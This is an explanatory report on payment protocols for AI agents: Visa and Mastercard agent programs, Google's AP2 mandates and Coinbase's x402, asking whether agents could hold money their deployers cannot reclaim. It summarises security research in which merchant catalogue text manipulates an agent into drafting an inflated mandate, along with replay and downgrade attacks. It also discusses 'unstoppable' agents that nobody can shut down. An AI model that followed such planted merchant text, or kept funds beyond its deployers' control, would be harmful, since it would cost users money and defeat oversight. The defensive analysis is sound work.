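# Payment Protocols for AI Agents and What They Mean for Power Among AI Systems

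## What it takes for one AI agent to pay another

An AI agent is a program that runs on an AI model and carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools and services. Many of those services charge money, and until recently an agent that reached a checkout or paywall had to wait for a person with a card. Since 2024, card networks, web companies and issuers of digital dollars have built ways for agents to pay by themselves. The industry calls this "agentic payments", a term that covers more than one kind of transaction. Weiss (2026), in *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*, uses it for agents that send and receive money for their human users, then describes agents paying each other for news articles and datasets. Different people may own the money after each kind of transaction.

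### The parts of a payment

An online purchase has several steps, and an agent may control only some of them. The first is authorisation, in which the payer approves the payment but no money moves. At settlement, the money changes hands and discharges the debt. Finality is the point after which the payment system itself will not reverse the settlement.

A credit card payment is authorised within moments but can take months to become final. Settlement commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The buyer may still get the charge reversed within 120 days, according to *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), a whitepaper from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

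A payment rail is a system, such as a card network or a blockchain, that moves money between parties. A payment protocol is the set of agreed messages the parties use to request, authorise and confirm a payment. One protocol may run over several rails.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly under fixed rules, so no single record-keeper runs it. Agents that pay over a blockchain mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The most common is USDC, issued by the company Circle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, explains that agents prefer stablecoins because they need a predictable unit of account and other crypto tokens swing in price. The survey also points out that stablecoins depend on institutions, even if the ledger under them does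 not. Large banks hold the reserves, and Circle can freeze tokens and does so to enforce sanctions.

To spend tokens, the payer signs a message with a secret key. A wallet is software or hardware that keeps such keys, and custody means control of them. The ledger's software checks that the signature is valid but not whether a person or a program produced it, so a program can use a wallet without proving its identity. Banks, however, ask that an account holder be a legal person. PYMNTS quoted Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, as saying, "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets."

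### Three cases

In the first case, an agent buys from a shop for a person. Mastercard (2025) gives the example of a woman about to turn 30 who chats with an agent about her birthday party. The agent picks out clothes from local boutiques and online retailers, then buys them for her. The money is hers throughout, and the sellers are ordinary businesses.

In the second case, an agent pays a service for data or computing. The x402 whitepaper gives the example of a trading program that buys stock prices at $0.02 per request. It also lists prices of $0.005 to classify an image and $0.50 for a minute on a graphics processor. One instruction from a person can lead to several such purchases. Mastercard (2026) describes a new flower shop's owner asking an agent to build the shop's website. The agent then buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages within a budget. These sellers may be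 fully automated, but a company owns each one and collects its earnings.

In the third case the payee is another agent, which keeps the money and spends it. Suppose a research agent pays five cents to an agent that translates documents. The translating agent adds the money to its own balance, which it spends next week on the servers it runs on. No person decided on that second payment, and perhaps none knows of it. According to Jin and colleagues, an agent must be able to earn as well as pay to have real independence.

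Announcements often conflate the second and third cases, and the ledger doesn't distinguish them because it records both as a transfer from one address to another. Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025) promise "economic autonomy for software" in *Introducing x402*, the post that launched Coinbase's protocol, but all five of their scenarios for AI agents are about spending. They quote a partner, Illia Polosukhin of the blockchain project NEAR, who expects "agent developers" to collect the revenue. Likewise, in the technical part of the whitepaper, the payee field holds the address of the developer's wallet.

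Coinbase had claimed a first payment between two AIs about eight months earlier, on 30 August 2024. According to PYMNTS, Armstrong's post said that one agent had bought "AI tokens" from another, meaning words that a language model had written. According to BeInCrypto's *Coinbase Announces Its First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction on Base Sepolia Network*, the payment ran on Base Sepolia, the test version of Coinbase's blockchain Base, and the paying agent's wallet got its funds from a faucet, a site that gives out free test tokens. If that report, from a single trade outlet, is right, nothing of value changed hands. Neither outlet reports what became of the proceeds, so the payment at most demonstrated the second case.

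### Four abilities

Whether a payment system can support the third case depends on what it lets an agent do. Four abilities matter:

1. to pay without a person's approval of each payment;
2. to receive money;
3. to keep a balance from one task to the next;
4. to keep that balance against the wishes of the people who deployed the agent.

An agent that shops for a person needs only the first of these, and sometimes only a limited form of it. In the agent program that Visa announced in *Find and Buy with AI* (2025), consumers set spending limits beforehand but still decide when to activate the payment credential. An agent that covers its own expenses from what it earns needs the first three.

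The fourth is different in kind and depends largely on who controls the wallet's key. If the deployer has a copy of the key, or can instruct a company that holds it, the deployer can empty the wallet whatever the agent does. If only the agent's program can reach the key, the deployer can still switch the program off, but the money may then be stuck in the wallet. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for programs that nobody can shut down, and they class them as a threat to prepare for.

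Two products from 2024 show how much systems can differ in which abilities on this list they provide. Skyfire, a startup founded by two former executives of the crypto company Ripple, launched its service on 21 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI payment processing startup Skyfire launches with $8.5M in funding* (2024), developers create a wallet for a language model and fill it from a bank account or with USDC. Users set budget limits, and Skyfire alerts them when the model tries to exceed the sum available. This provides the first ability and a form of the third, since money stays in the wallet between purchases, though people put it there.

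In November 2024, the payments company Stripe released a toolkit for agents (The Letter Two, *Stripe Releases SDK Enabling Payment and Billing Capabilities for AI Agents*, 2024). Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows* uses the purchase of a flight as an example. The agent lists the options and the person chooses one. The software then creates a single-use virtual card with a $300 limit, and can cancel it after the purchase. The agent has no balance of its own. It can also invoice a customer through the Stripe account of the business that runs it. Stripe called the toolkit an early exploration and advised developers to begin in test mode, because an agent's behavior can vary from one run to the next.

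### Why a card charge fits a small payment badly

Stripe's standard US rate for an online card payment, which Jin and colleagues cite, is 2.9% of the price plus a fixed $0.30. For a call to a data service that costs $0.05, the fee is

0.029 × $0.05 + $0.30 = $0.30145,

or about six times the price. Five cents is a realistic figure: the 11.64 million x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted over 30 days in the summer of 2026 averaged about five and a half. At this rate the fee exceeds the price of anything that costs less than about $0.31, and it does not fall to a tenth of the price until the price reaches about $4.23.

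The processor cannot simply waive the fixed part, because it has fixed costs too. For example, Visa's US fee schedule lists a flat $0.30 for certain supermarket debit payments as interchange, the fee that goes to the bank that issued the card.

Card fees make payments of a few cents impractical only if the seller charges each one separately. Jin and colleagues conclude more broadly that agents which pay a few cents per call cannot rely on card networks. A thousand calls at $0.05 incur $301.45 in fees if the seller charges each one to a card separately, but $1.75, or 3.5%, if the seller puts them all on one $50 bill. Prepaid credits and monthly subscriptions combine charges in this way, but someone must open an account with each seller, and either the buyer pays in advance or the seller gives credit. That is a small nuisance for a firm that uses the same three suppliers all year, but it is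 impractical for an agent that needs one answer from a service it has never used before.

Coinbase claims that stablecoins make single small payments cheap enough, but its fee figures are inconsistent. The whitepaper puts the network fee on Base below $0.0001, while the launch post of the same day, 6 May 2025, says that fees on such networks have fallen to one cent. The difference determines whether the smallest payments make sense, because one cent is a fifth of the price of a $0.05 call and twice the price of the $0.005 image classification in the whitepaper's list. The whitepaper also promises settlement in 200 milliseconds with no chargebacks. This suits sellers, who can hand over the data at once, more than buyers, who cannot get their money back through the payment system if the answer is worthless.

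### Earlier micropayments

People have wanted to charge a few cents for a web page for about as long as the web has existed. HTTP, the protocol for requests between browsers and websites, has long had a status code for it, 402 "Payment Required", and its designers imagined browsers that would pay as they went. Allen and colleagues attribute the failure of these micropayments to people finding it tiring to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. Online shops therefore did well with larger purchases, and most of the web came to rely on advertising. Micropayments still did not catch on when cryptocurrency later made transfers cheaper and possible without banks, so Allen and colleagues infer that the obstacle was human decision-making rather than payment technology.

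That inference is a little too quick, because at least some of the crypto attempts had a cost problem as well as a human one. Reppel, Dalal and Kim recall an earlier attempt at the company 21.co that used Bitcoin payment channels (arrangements for many small payments between two parties), which were expensive to open and close.

Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* goes furthest in blaming human payers, arguing that they are the only reason micropayments failed for 30 years and that an agent does not hesitate over a tenth of a cent. It adds that an agent whose task depends on a particular dataset has to pay for it. This overstates the case, because an agent may find a free dataset that will do, and whoever funds the agent still has to decide on a budget. Allen and colleagues make the more modest claim that the user sets a policy once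 and the agent applies it to each purchase. They also think the crypto community has yet to show with numbers that its payment rails serve agents better than centralised ones.

### Launches from 2024 to 2026

Most of the systems that followed Skyfire and Stripe's toolkit arrived in two bursts in 2025. Mastercard, Visa and Coinbase announced theirs within eight days that spring. In September, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which supports cards and stablecoins, and OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), for shop purchases made inside a chatbot.

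A shared protocol alone does not save sellers much work. Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* estimates that a seller may need up to six months to support each new AI agent, even with ACP. Stripe sells a product that shortens this work, so the estimate deserves some caution. Visa (2026) launched a competing product in April.

The second burst came between March and July 2026. The x402 Foundation, which now looks after Coinbase's protocol, falls only partly within this period because its founders announced it three times, starting in 2025. Covering Companies' *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025) reported the plan on 30 September 2025. The nonprofit Linux Foundation took on the project in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026) and declared it operational in July, with 40 members (Linux Foundation, 2026).

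| Date | Launch | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2024 | Skyfire | Wallets for AI models, which developers fill | SiliconANGLE |
| 30 August 2024 | Coinbase's "AI to AI" payment | A demonstration, reportedly on a test network | PYMNTS, BeInCrypto |
| November 2024 | Stripe agent toolkit | Single-use cards and invoicing for agents | The Letter Two, Stripe |
| 29 April 2025 | Mastercard Agent Pay | Card payments by registered agents | Mastercard |
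| 30 April 2025 | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Card payments by agents within the consumer's limits | Visa |
| 6 May 2025 | x402 | Stablecoin payment inside a web request | Reppel and colleagues |
| September 2025 | AP2 (Google) | Protocol for card and stablecoin purchases | Weiss |
| September 2025 | ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | Protocol for checkout inside a chatbot | Stripe, undated |
| 18 March 2026 | Machine Payments Protocol (Stripe and Tempo) | Payments by agents in ordinary currency or crypto | Weiss |
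| 8 April 2026 | Visa Intelligent Commerce Connect | One connection for sellers to several agent systems | Visa |
| 10 June 2026 | Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Payments down to fractions of a cent | Mastercard |
| 14 July 2026 | x402 Foundation begins operating | Shared governance of x402 | Linux Foundation |

By the spring of 2026, it was hard to divide the field into a card camp and a stablecoin camp, as one still could a year earlier. Visa wrote the card specification for the Machine Payments Protocol, whose other payment rail is Tempo's blockchain. Mastercard's service for machines settles over cards, bank accounts and stablecoins. Visa, Mastercard and American Express all belong to the x402 Foundation, as do Coinbase and Circle.

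The companies' public statements have come closer to the third case than their products have. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, spoke in June 2026 of services that agents buy and sell among themselves. But in the service he was launching, organisations set the authorisation rules and spending limits, and the software enforces them. None of the twelve launches gives an agent the fourth ability, which is to hold money that its deployers cannot take back.

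## Spending on a person's authority

Suppose a traveller wants a flight for less than $400 and goes to bed before any airline offers one. Her agent can buy the ticket overnight only if the airline, the card network and her bank all accept a purchase she did not make herself. Card networks handle this with a substitute card number that works within limits the network can check. Google's AP2 gives the companies involved a signed record of what she allowed, and does not require a particular payment system. In both designs, the money stays in her account until the airline charges her.

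### Registering the agent and limiting the card

Developers need Visa's approval before their agents can pay through Visa Intelligent Commerce. They must complete certification programs, meet security requirements and enter their agents in the Visa Agent Registry Service. When an agent later asks for card details, Visa uses the registration to validate the agent's signature. Visa therefore decides which agents can take part before any shopper or shop can choose among them.

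The shopper then adds a card. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a developer guide from the payment technology company Basis Theory, describes the steps. She confirms with a one-time code that the card is hers and creates a passkey, a login key that she unlocks with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. Visa issues an agent card token, a substitute card number for that one agent, so the agent never sees the real number.

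Next, the agent's software files an instruction that contains the spending rules for a purchase, and the shopper approves it with her passkey. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* gives the example of a $500 ceiling for a hotel or an airline ticket. The token carries the limit, and Visa loads the instruction into VisaNet, the network that processes its card payments.

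Developer guides differ on when the shopper approves a purchase. In the payment company Juspay's purchase flow, she picks a product and then uses her passkey, so the agent can't buy a ticket for her if the fare drops while she is asleep. In Basis Theory's flow, she approves after the spending rules are set and before the agent collects the card details, so the purchase can happen some hours later.

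### How a shop recognises the agent

The software that shops use to block bots can also turn away an agent acting for a paying customer. TechAfrica News (2025) lists this among the problems that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released on 14 October 2025, is meant to solve. In *Securing agentic commerce*, a post on the blog of the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, Lohe and Allen write that Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's proposal for bots to sign their requests to websites.

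Each agent developer has a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays with the developer, while anyone can use the public key to check them. Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of public keys for the agents registered with them. When a signed request reaches a shop that relies on Cloudflare, Cloudflare does the following:

1. It confirms that the request contains a signature and a description of what the signature covers.
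2. It looks up the agent's public key, in the directory if necessary.
3. It checks that the signature is still within its validity period, which is one hour in the post's example.
4. It rejects the request if it has recently seen the same nonce, a value that the agent should use only once.
5. It reads a tag that marks the agent as browsing or paying.
6. It reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed.
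7. It verifies the signature on that text with the public key.

In the post's example, the signature covers the website's address and the page, but not the goods or the price. The airline can tell from these checks that a registered agent sent the request, but not whether the traveller wanted this flight. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. An agent can also tell the shop whether its user already has an account there, according to VentureBeat.

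A shop can recognize an agent and still refuse to sell to it. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's bot protection if the site's owner switched it on. The first version of Visa's protocol applies only to Visa's network, though Visa is working with Coinbase to make it compatible with x402.

### From approval to settlement

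At 3 a.m. an airline offers the flight for $385. The agent asks for the card details and quotes the number of the instruction the traveller approved. The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payment processor that Visa owns, describes this step. The agent receives the tokenised card and enters it in the airline's guest checkout form, or sends it through the airline's software interface if it has one. The airline can treat the charge much like any other card payment.

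Visa compares the transaction with the stored instruction and, if they match, passes it to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines it, which completes the authorisation. If the bank approves, settlement follows later, when the card system rather than the agent moves the money to the airline.

If the fare were $412, the transaction would not match the instruction and Visa should not pass it on. The main strength of the card design is that the limit sits outside the agent, so an agent that misreads its budget still cannot exceed it. But a price limit does not stop the agent from buying a $385 ticket to the wrong city. Whether Visa can catch that mistake depends on how much detail the instruction contains and how much of it Visa can compare with an ordinary card message.

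ACP is the checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial comparison and not a strong source, describes it as tied to a single payment rail, Stripe's SharedPaymentToken, which replaces the buyer's payment details as an agent card token does. If so, a shop that adopts ACP relies on Stripe for the payment, whereas AP2 works with any payment method for which someone has defined a format.

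### What AP2's mandates contain

A card token can enforce a limit, but it is poor evidence of what the cardholder asked for. AP2 provides better evidence through mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a person has allowed an agent to buy and on what terms. Google changed the mandates considerably in version 0.2, released in April 2026.

| Version | Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it |
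|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Intent | The request as the agent understood it, shopping criteria, permitted payment methods, expiry | The person |
| 0.1 | Cart | Exact goods, price, destination and payment method | The merchant, then the person |
| 0.1 | Payment | Notice to the card network and bank that an agent took part, and whether the person was present | The person, on a trusted device |
| 0.2 | Open Checkout | Conditions on what the agent may buy | The person, or the agent's provider for her |
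| 0.2 | Open Payment | Limits on amount, payees, payment method and dates | The person, or the agent's provider for her |
| 0.2 | Closed Checkout | One final order | As above if the person is present, otherwise the agent |
| 0.2 | Closed Payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method for that order | As above if the person is present, otherwise the agent |

In version 0.2, the Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that holds the person's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider), the merchant's payment processor and, if there is one, the card network. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one final order.

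The change mattered most for purchases made while the person is away. Version 0.1 defined the Intent Mandate for these purchases, but its roadmap left full support for later. The mandate also left much to the seller's judgment. In an example from AP2, a user asks for two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. The merchant has three sets of seats that fit, so it can either choose for her or require her to come back and pick. Version 0.2 puts the limits in fields that ordinary software can compare with the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires such software for every check, even where a company otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages.

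Version 0.2 also makes it easier to hide the buyer's maximum price from the seller. The concert buyer's Intent Mandate shows the merchant the $1,000 budget, and the merchant can raise its price to match. In version 0.2, the price limit belongs in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant does not need to see, and the agent must reveal only the conditions that each check requires. However, AP2 lets one company fill several roles, so a merchant may process its own payments, which weakens the separation.

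AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the person the mandate and records her consent, and no language model may run it. After she approves, the signature can come from her own key or the agent provider's. If it comes from the provider's key, the airline and the wallet company are relying on the provider's word that she agreed, and AP2 has them keep a list of the providers they trust.

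### The flight under AP2

If the traveller is awake, the purchase is simple. The airline signs an offer, the agent drafts the two closed mandates, and she approves both on the trusted surface. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, since she sees and approves the final order either way.

If she is asleep, the purchase has two parts, one in the evening and one at night. The steps below apply the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples* to her flight.

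1. In the evening, the agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate with the route and date, and an open Payment Mandate with a list of acceptable airlines and a maximum of 39999, because AP2 counts in cents. Both mandates expire at 7 a.m. and contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
2. The trusted surface shows her the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
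3. At 3 a.m., an airline offers the flight for $385 and signs that offer.
4. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for $385 and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the airline's offer, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone altered the offer.
5. The credential provider checks that the airline is on the list, that $385 is within the limit and that the agent's key matches the one in the open mandate. It then issues a payment token.
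6. The airline checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets her conditions, then starts the payment.
7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The agent receives one signed receipt from the airline and another from the processor.

In step 5, the credential provider can also show the Payment Mandate to the card network and get a restricted card token in return. This lets AP2 run on top of a card program, with the mandates serving as evidence and the card network moving the money.

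At $412 the credential provider must refuse and return an error. The merchant or the provider may also send an error that prompts the traveller to return and approve the purchase herself, but she is asleep and may lose the fare.

The specification leaves some practical problems unsolved. It recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and the sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lasts one hour. An overnight search needs an approval that lasts eight hours or more, which gives a thief or a faulty program longer to misuse it. The same document defines the maximum amount in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, which only makes sense in dollars. If one company read the field as cents and another read it as dollars, their limits would differ by a factor of 100.

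Any wish that the mandate's fields cannot express also goes unchecked. If the traveller says "no awful layovers", the airline's software can enforce that only after someone defines a type of condition for layovers and a rule for testing it. Otherwise, avoiding awful layovers depends on the agent's judgment.

### The handover to FIDO

Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, now develop the specification, and the code remains public on GitHub.

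Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out how companies define and pass on a person's consent, and that Verifiable Intent lets a bank, card network or merchant check that consent afterwards. The system ties the person to a cryptographic key, records her limits, and can show the merchant and the bank different parts of the record. It works without AP2. Mastercard sees it as filling a gap left by signed web requests, because it records what the cardholder wanted as well as identifying the agent.

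Kaushik argues that without a common standard, each company would describe consent in its own way and merchants would have to support every version. His organisation gains from that argument, but the number of launches since 2024 supports it. AP2 has seen little use that outsiders can examine. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its sample programs only imitate real payment companies. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues reported in *Beyond the Mandate* that they could find no complete public deployment to test, and that Google's public code covered only part of the protocol.

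### Using one approval twice

Suppose the agent's payment request times out and the agent tries again. If the first request went through, the traveller may end up with two tickets. Reusing a valid authorisation like this is called replay. It can happen without an attacker because agents retry failed steps and run tasks in parallel.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this problem and a related one, in which someone takes a mandate meant for one merchant and presents it to another. They point out that in February 2026 AP2 required signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to refuse a mandate that had already been used. It also left implementers to check that a mandate had reached the right merchant. AP2's first specification had listed merchant matching and time gaps as risks. A thief might not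 need to break into the agent, because companies often copy requests into debugging logs, and a logged mandate remains valid until it expires.

Their defence is a checkpoint that every request must pass before it reaches the merchant. The signed mandate contains a hash of its intended context,

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The checkpoint computes the hash again from the actual request and rejects any mismatch, which stops a mandate at the wrong merchant. Each mandate also has a nonce. The checkpoint looks the nonce up and records it in one indivisible operation, so that two copies arriving at the same moment cannot both pass.

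In simulations, the checkpoint stopped every attack, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. This result largely follows from the test's design, because the researchers left both defences out of the baseline and then tested it with attacks that those defences block. A comparison with one defence switched off at a time is more useful, because it shows that each stops attacks the other misses. The speed test is also more useful, though it used a mock merchant. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 requests per second.

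The traveller's overnight approval would strain this design. The checkpoint rejects mandates older than a set time window and remembers each nonce for the length of that window. With a one-minute window and 10,000 requests per second, it has to remember

10,000 × 60 = 600,000

nonces. A mandate signed at bedtime needs a window of about eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, and the same traffic then requires 288 million.

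Version 0.2 of AP2 eases this problem because the agent signs the closed mandate at the time of purchase, so that mandate can expire quickly even if the open one lasts all night. It also deals with the wrong-merchant attack, because the closed Payment Mandate contains the hash of one merchant's signed offer and fails the check if anyone attaches it to another offer.

Replay is harder to rule out. Version 0.2 forbids the agent to try another purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. But the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates can't rely on it to follow this rule and must keep their own record of what it has already used. Aviv and colleagues still list replay among the threats to version 0.2. They rate its severity 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several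 agents could use the same approval at once, both in the medium band.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

A more basic problem is that an attacker can influence what the agent writes before anyone signs it, without tampering with the signatures. Aviv and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2. Eight scored high in at least one of the five system layouts they considered, and the researchers demonstrated all eight on a test system they built.

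In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A recent change to the agent's written instructions has made it more willing to accept exceptions. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no limit on who can receive the money. The user sees the merchant's explanation but no warning from the agent, and approves the mandate. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

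The attack works only if all of those weaknesses are present and the user accepts a ceiling $30 above her own. That makes it less likely, but the remedy is simple. Ordinary code, not the language model, should compare the mandate with the user's stated limit. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state plainly if the agent may pay anyone, and refuse to sign unless the user has agreed to both. Card programs need the same precaution because their shoppers also approve an instruction written by the agent's software.

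Another demonstration involves a stolen card. Payment companies use risk information to decide whether to ask for further proof, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone. According to AP2's documents, the trusted surface collects this information, but in Google's sample code the shopping agent fills it in and nobody checks its source. A thief who runs his own agent can therefore report a low risk and claim the extra check has already taken place. The researchers propose that companies accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it.

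An attacker can also bring back old weaknesses. In a third demonstration, a false address one character off from the real one leads the agent to a service that supports only version 0.1, so the purchase goes ahead without the newer replay defences. An agent that requires an exact match and refuses to fall back to the older version is safe from this attack.

The demonstrations show that these failures are possible, but not that they are common. The researchers built the system they attacked, and did not test whether a card network or bank would have caught the bad payments. Their severity scores look fairly reproducible, since eight other experts who rated a sample of the threats chose the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings.

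### Paying without being paid

Both designs give an agent the first of the four abilities, paying without a person approving each payment. AP2 version 0.2 goes further than the single-purchase instruction in Basis Theory's guide, because it lets a person authorize an agent to pay once a month, up to twelve times, within a total budget. With the card programs, an agent can make a purchase while a person sleeps if she has approved it in advance.

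Neither gives the agent a balance. A $1,000 budget under AP2 is permission to draw on the shopper's account, and any unspent money remains hers. The agent also can't keep that permission against her wishes. She can remove her card, the mandate can expire, and the bank can decline the payment. The agent therefore lacks the third and fourth abilities.

Whether an agent can receive money is less clear. An agent card token can only be used to pay, and the shop gets the money. In AP2, an agent can act for the merchant by showing goods, negotiating and handling the checkout. AP2 also invites developers to build payments "between two AI Agents". But the Payment Mandate must name a merchant as payee, and version 0.1 describes the seller's agent as working for whoever expects the money. An agent that sells translations this way can take the order, but its owner collects the five cents.

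AP2's format would not necessarily stop an agent from collecting the money. Its sample mandates list the payee by identifier, name and website, and one sample purchase pays through x402, which can send money to a blockchain wallet. If an agent controlled that wallet and the buyer's mandate allowed the payee, AP2 could authorise the payment without showing whether a company or a program would keep the money. The wallet, rather than AP2, would let the agent receive and hold it. AP2 version 0.2 also leaves out delegation between agents, so a shopping agent could not use it in a standard way to hand part of its spending authority to another agent.

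## x402: a stablecoin payment inside a web request

x402 starts with a web server that charges for something, whereas AP2 and the card programs start with a person who approves a purchase. A program requests a paid page or service, the server replies with a price, and the program pays and repeats the request. Nobody has to register the agent first, and the seller doesn't need to know who or what is paying.

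### One cent from agent A to agent B

Suppose agent A needs a paragraph translated and agent B sells translations for $0.01. USDC divides each dollar into a million units, so the price is 10,000 units. B uses a facilitator, a third party that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain for B. The steps are based on Coinbase's *How x402 Works*.

1. A sends B an ordinary web request with the paragraph in it.
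2. B replies with status code 402 and a list of acceptable ways to pay. Each entry gives a price (10,000 units), a token (USDC), a network (Base) and a payee (B's address). No money moves at this point.
3. A chooses an entry, and its wallet signs a transfer authorisation for that amount.
4. A sends the same request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. B passes the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks the signature and whether A's address holds enough USDC.
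6. If the check succeeds, B translates the paragraph.
7. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. This is the settlement.
8. B sends A the translation and a receipt with the transaction's identifier.

According to Base's developer documentation, the whole exchange takes seconds. With the steps in this order, B does the translation before it is paid but delivers it only afterwards. A pays before seeing the translation, and none of the steps checks its quality.

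### What A signs

On Base and similar networks, the usual authorisation for USDC follows a standard called EIP-3009 or ERC-3009, which Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*, still label a draft. A's signature covers six fields:

| Field | Value in A's payment |
|---|---|
| Payer | A's address |
| Payee | B's address |
| Value | 10,000 units |
| Valid after | The present moment or earlier |
| Valid before | A deadline, one hour ahead in the standard's example |
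| Nonce | A random number that A uses only once |

The token contract, the blockchain program that keeps USDC balances, enforces these terms. It checks that the time window is open, that A has not already used the nonce and that the signature belongs to A's address. It then marks the nonce as used and moves the tokens in the same transaction. The signature also covers the blockchain and the token contract, so nobody can reuse it on another blockchain or for another token.

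The standard lets someone other than the payer submit the transfer and pay the network fee, so A needs USDC but not the separate token used for network fees. Random nonces also suit an agent that runs tasks in parallel. If nonces had to be sequential, a payment that reached the blockchain before its turn would fail.

Anyone who obtains the signed message can submit it, though they can't change the payee or the amount. If an eavesdropper submitted A's authorisation first, B would still get the cent, but the facilitator's attempt would fail and B's software might treat A as not having paid. The standard also has a kind of transfer that only the payee can submit, but *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that x402's basic scheme requires the kind anyone can submit.

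### The move to version 2

The payment works the same way in both versions of x402, but the messages are formatted differently. Version 2, released on 11 December 2025, puts all the payment data into headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web message. This frees the body of the 402 reply for other content, such as a page for human visitors (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025, *Introducing x402 V2*).

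| Content | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and other terms | Body of the 402 reply | `PAYMENT-REQUIRED` header |
| Signed authorisation | `X-PAYMENT` header | `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header |
| Receipt | `X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header | `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header |

Version 2 also identifies networks by a standard code instead of a nickname, and lets a seller set a different payee for each request, which a marketplace needs. The project's software still supports version 1.

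### B pays C

B now holds 10,000 units. It needs to check a legal term in the next paragraph, so it calls agent C, which sells glossary lookups for $0.004. C replies with a 402 and a price of 4,000 units. B, now the payer, signs an authorisation with its own key, and C's facilitator settles the payment, leaving B with 6,000 units.

The facilitators' fees take a large share of such small sums. Coinbase charges sellers $0.001 for each blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 in a month. If B and C have both used up their free transactions, B is left with $0.005 and C with $0.003. The fee is 10% of B's price and 25% of C's, and a service priced below $0.001 would lose money on every sale. Batch settlement lowers the fee per payment by combining many payments in one transaction.

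The two payments are independent, so A needs no information about C, and C needs none about how B got its money. The protocol gives B the same role whether it is a translation company's server or a program that nobody is monitoring.

B needs an address with money in it and the key to that address to spend money, but only an address to receive it. According to Coinbase, a seller can use any address it controls, including one in a wallet whose key no company holds. An agent that sells something also needs a public web address and, if it uses Coinbase's facilitator, credentials from a Coinbase developer account. B could instead use another facilitator, or submit transfers itself if it runs blockchain software and pays the network fees.

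x402 therefore supports the first two of the four abilities, to pay without a person's approval of each payment and to receive money. B's wallet provides the third by storing the balance between tasks. x402 doesn't regulate who else can use B's key, so it leaves the fourth open. Base's documentation shows how little an agent needs to open a business. A user types an instruction to set up a paid endpoint "for my market data at $0.01 per request", and the agent configures and deploys it. The word "my" matters here, because in that example the data and presumably the income belong to the user.

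### Other ways to carry the messages

The same exchange can happen outside ordinary web requests. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues at Cloudflare describe a tool that charges one cent to square a number. An agent calls the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI models to use tools. The developer decides whether the agent can pay automatically or must ask a person first.

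Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents send each other tasks and results, and an extension puts x402 inside those messages. B's reply to a task contains the price and payee, A's next message contains the signed authorisation, and B's final message contains the result and receipt. The signature and transfer work as before. Ling and colleagues caution that researchers have hardly examined the security of x402 combined with A2A, AP2 and MCP.

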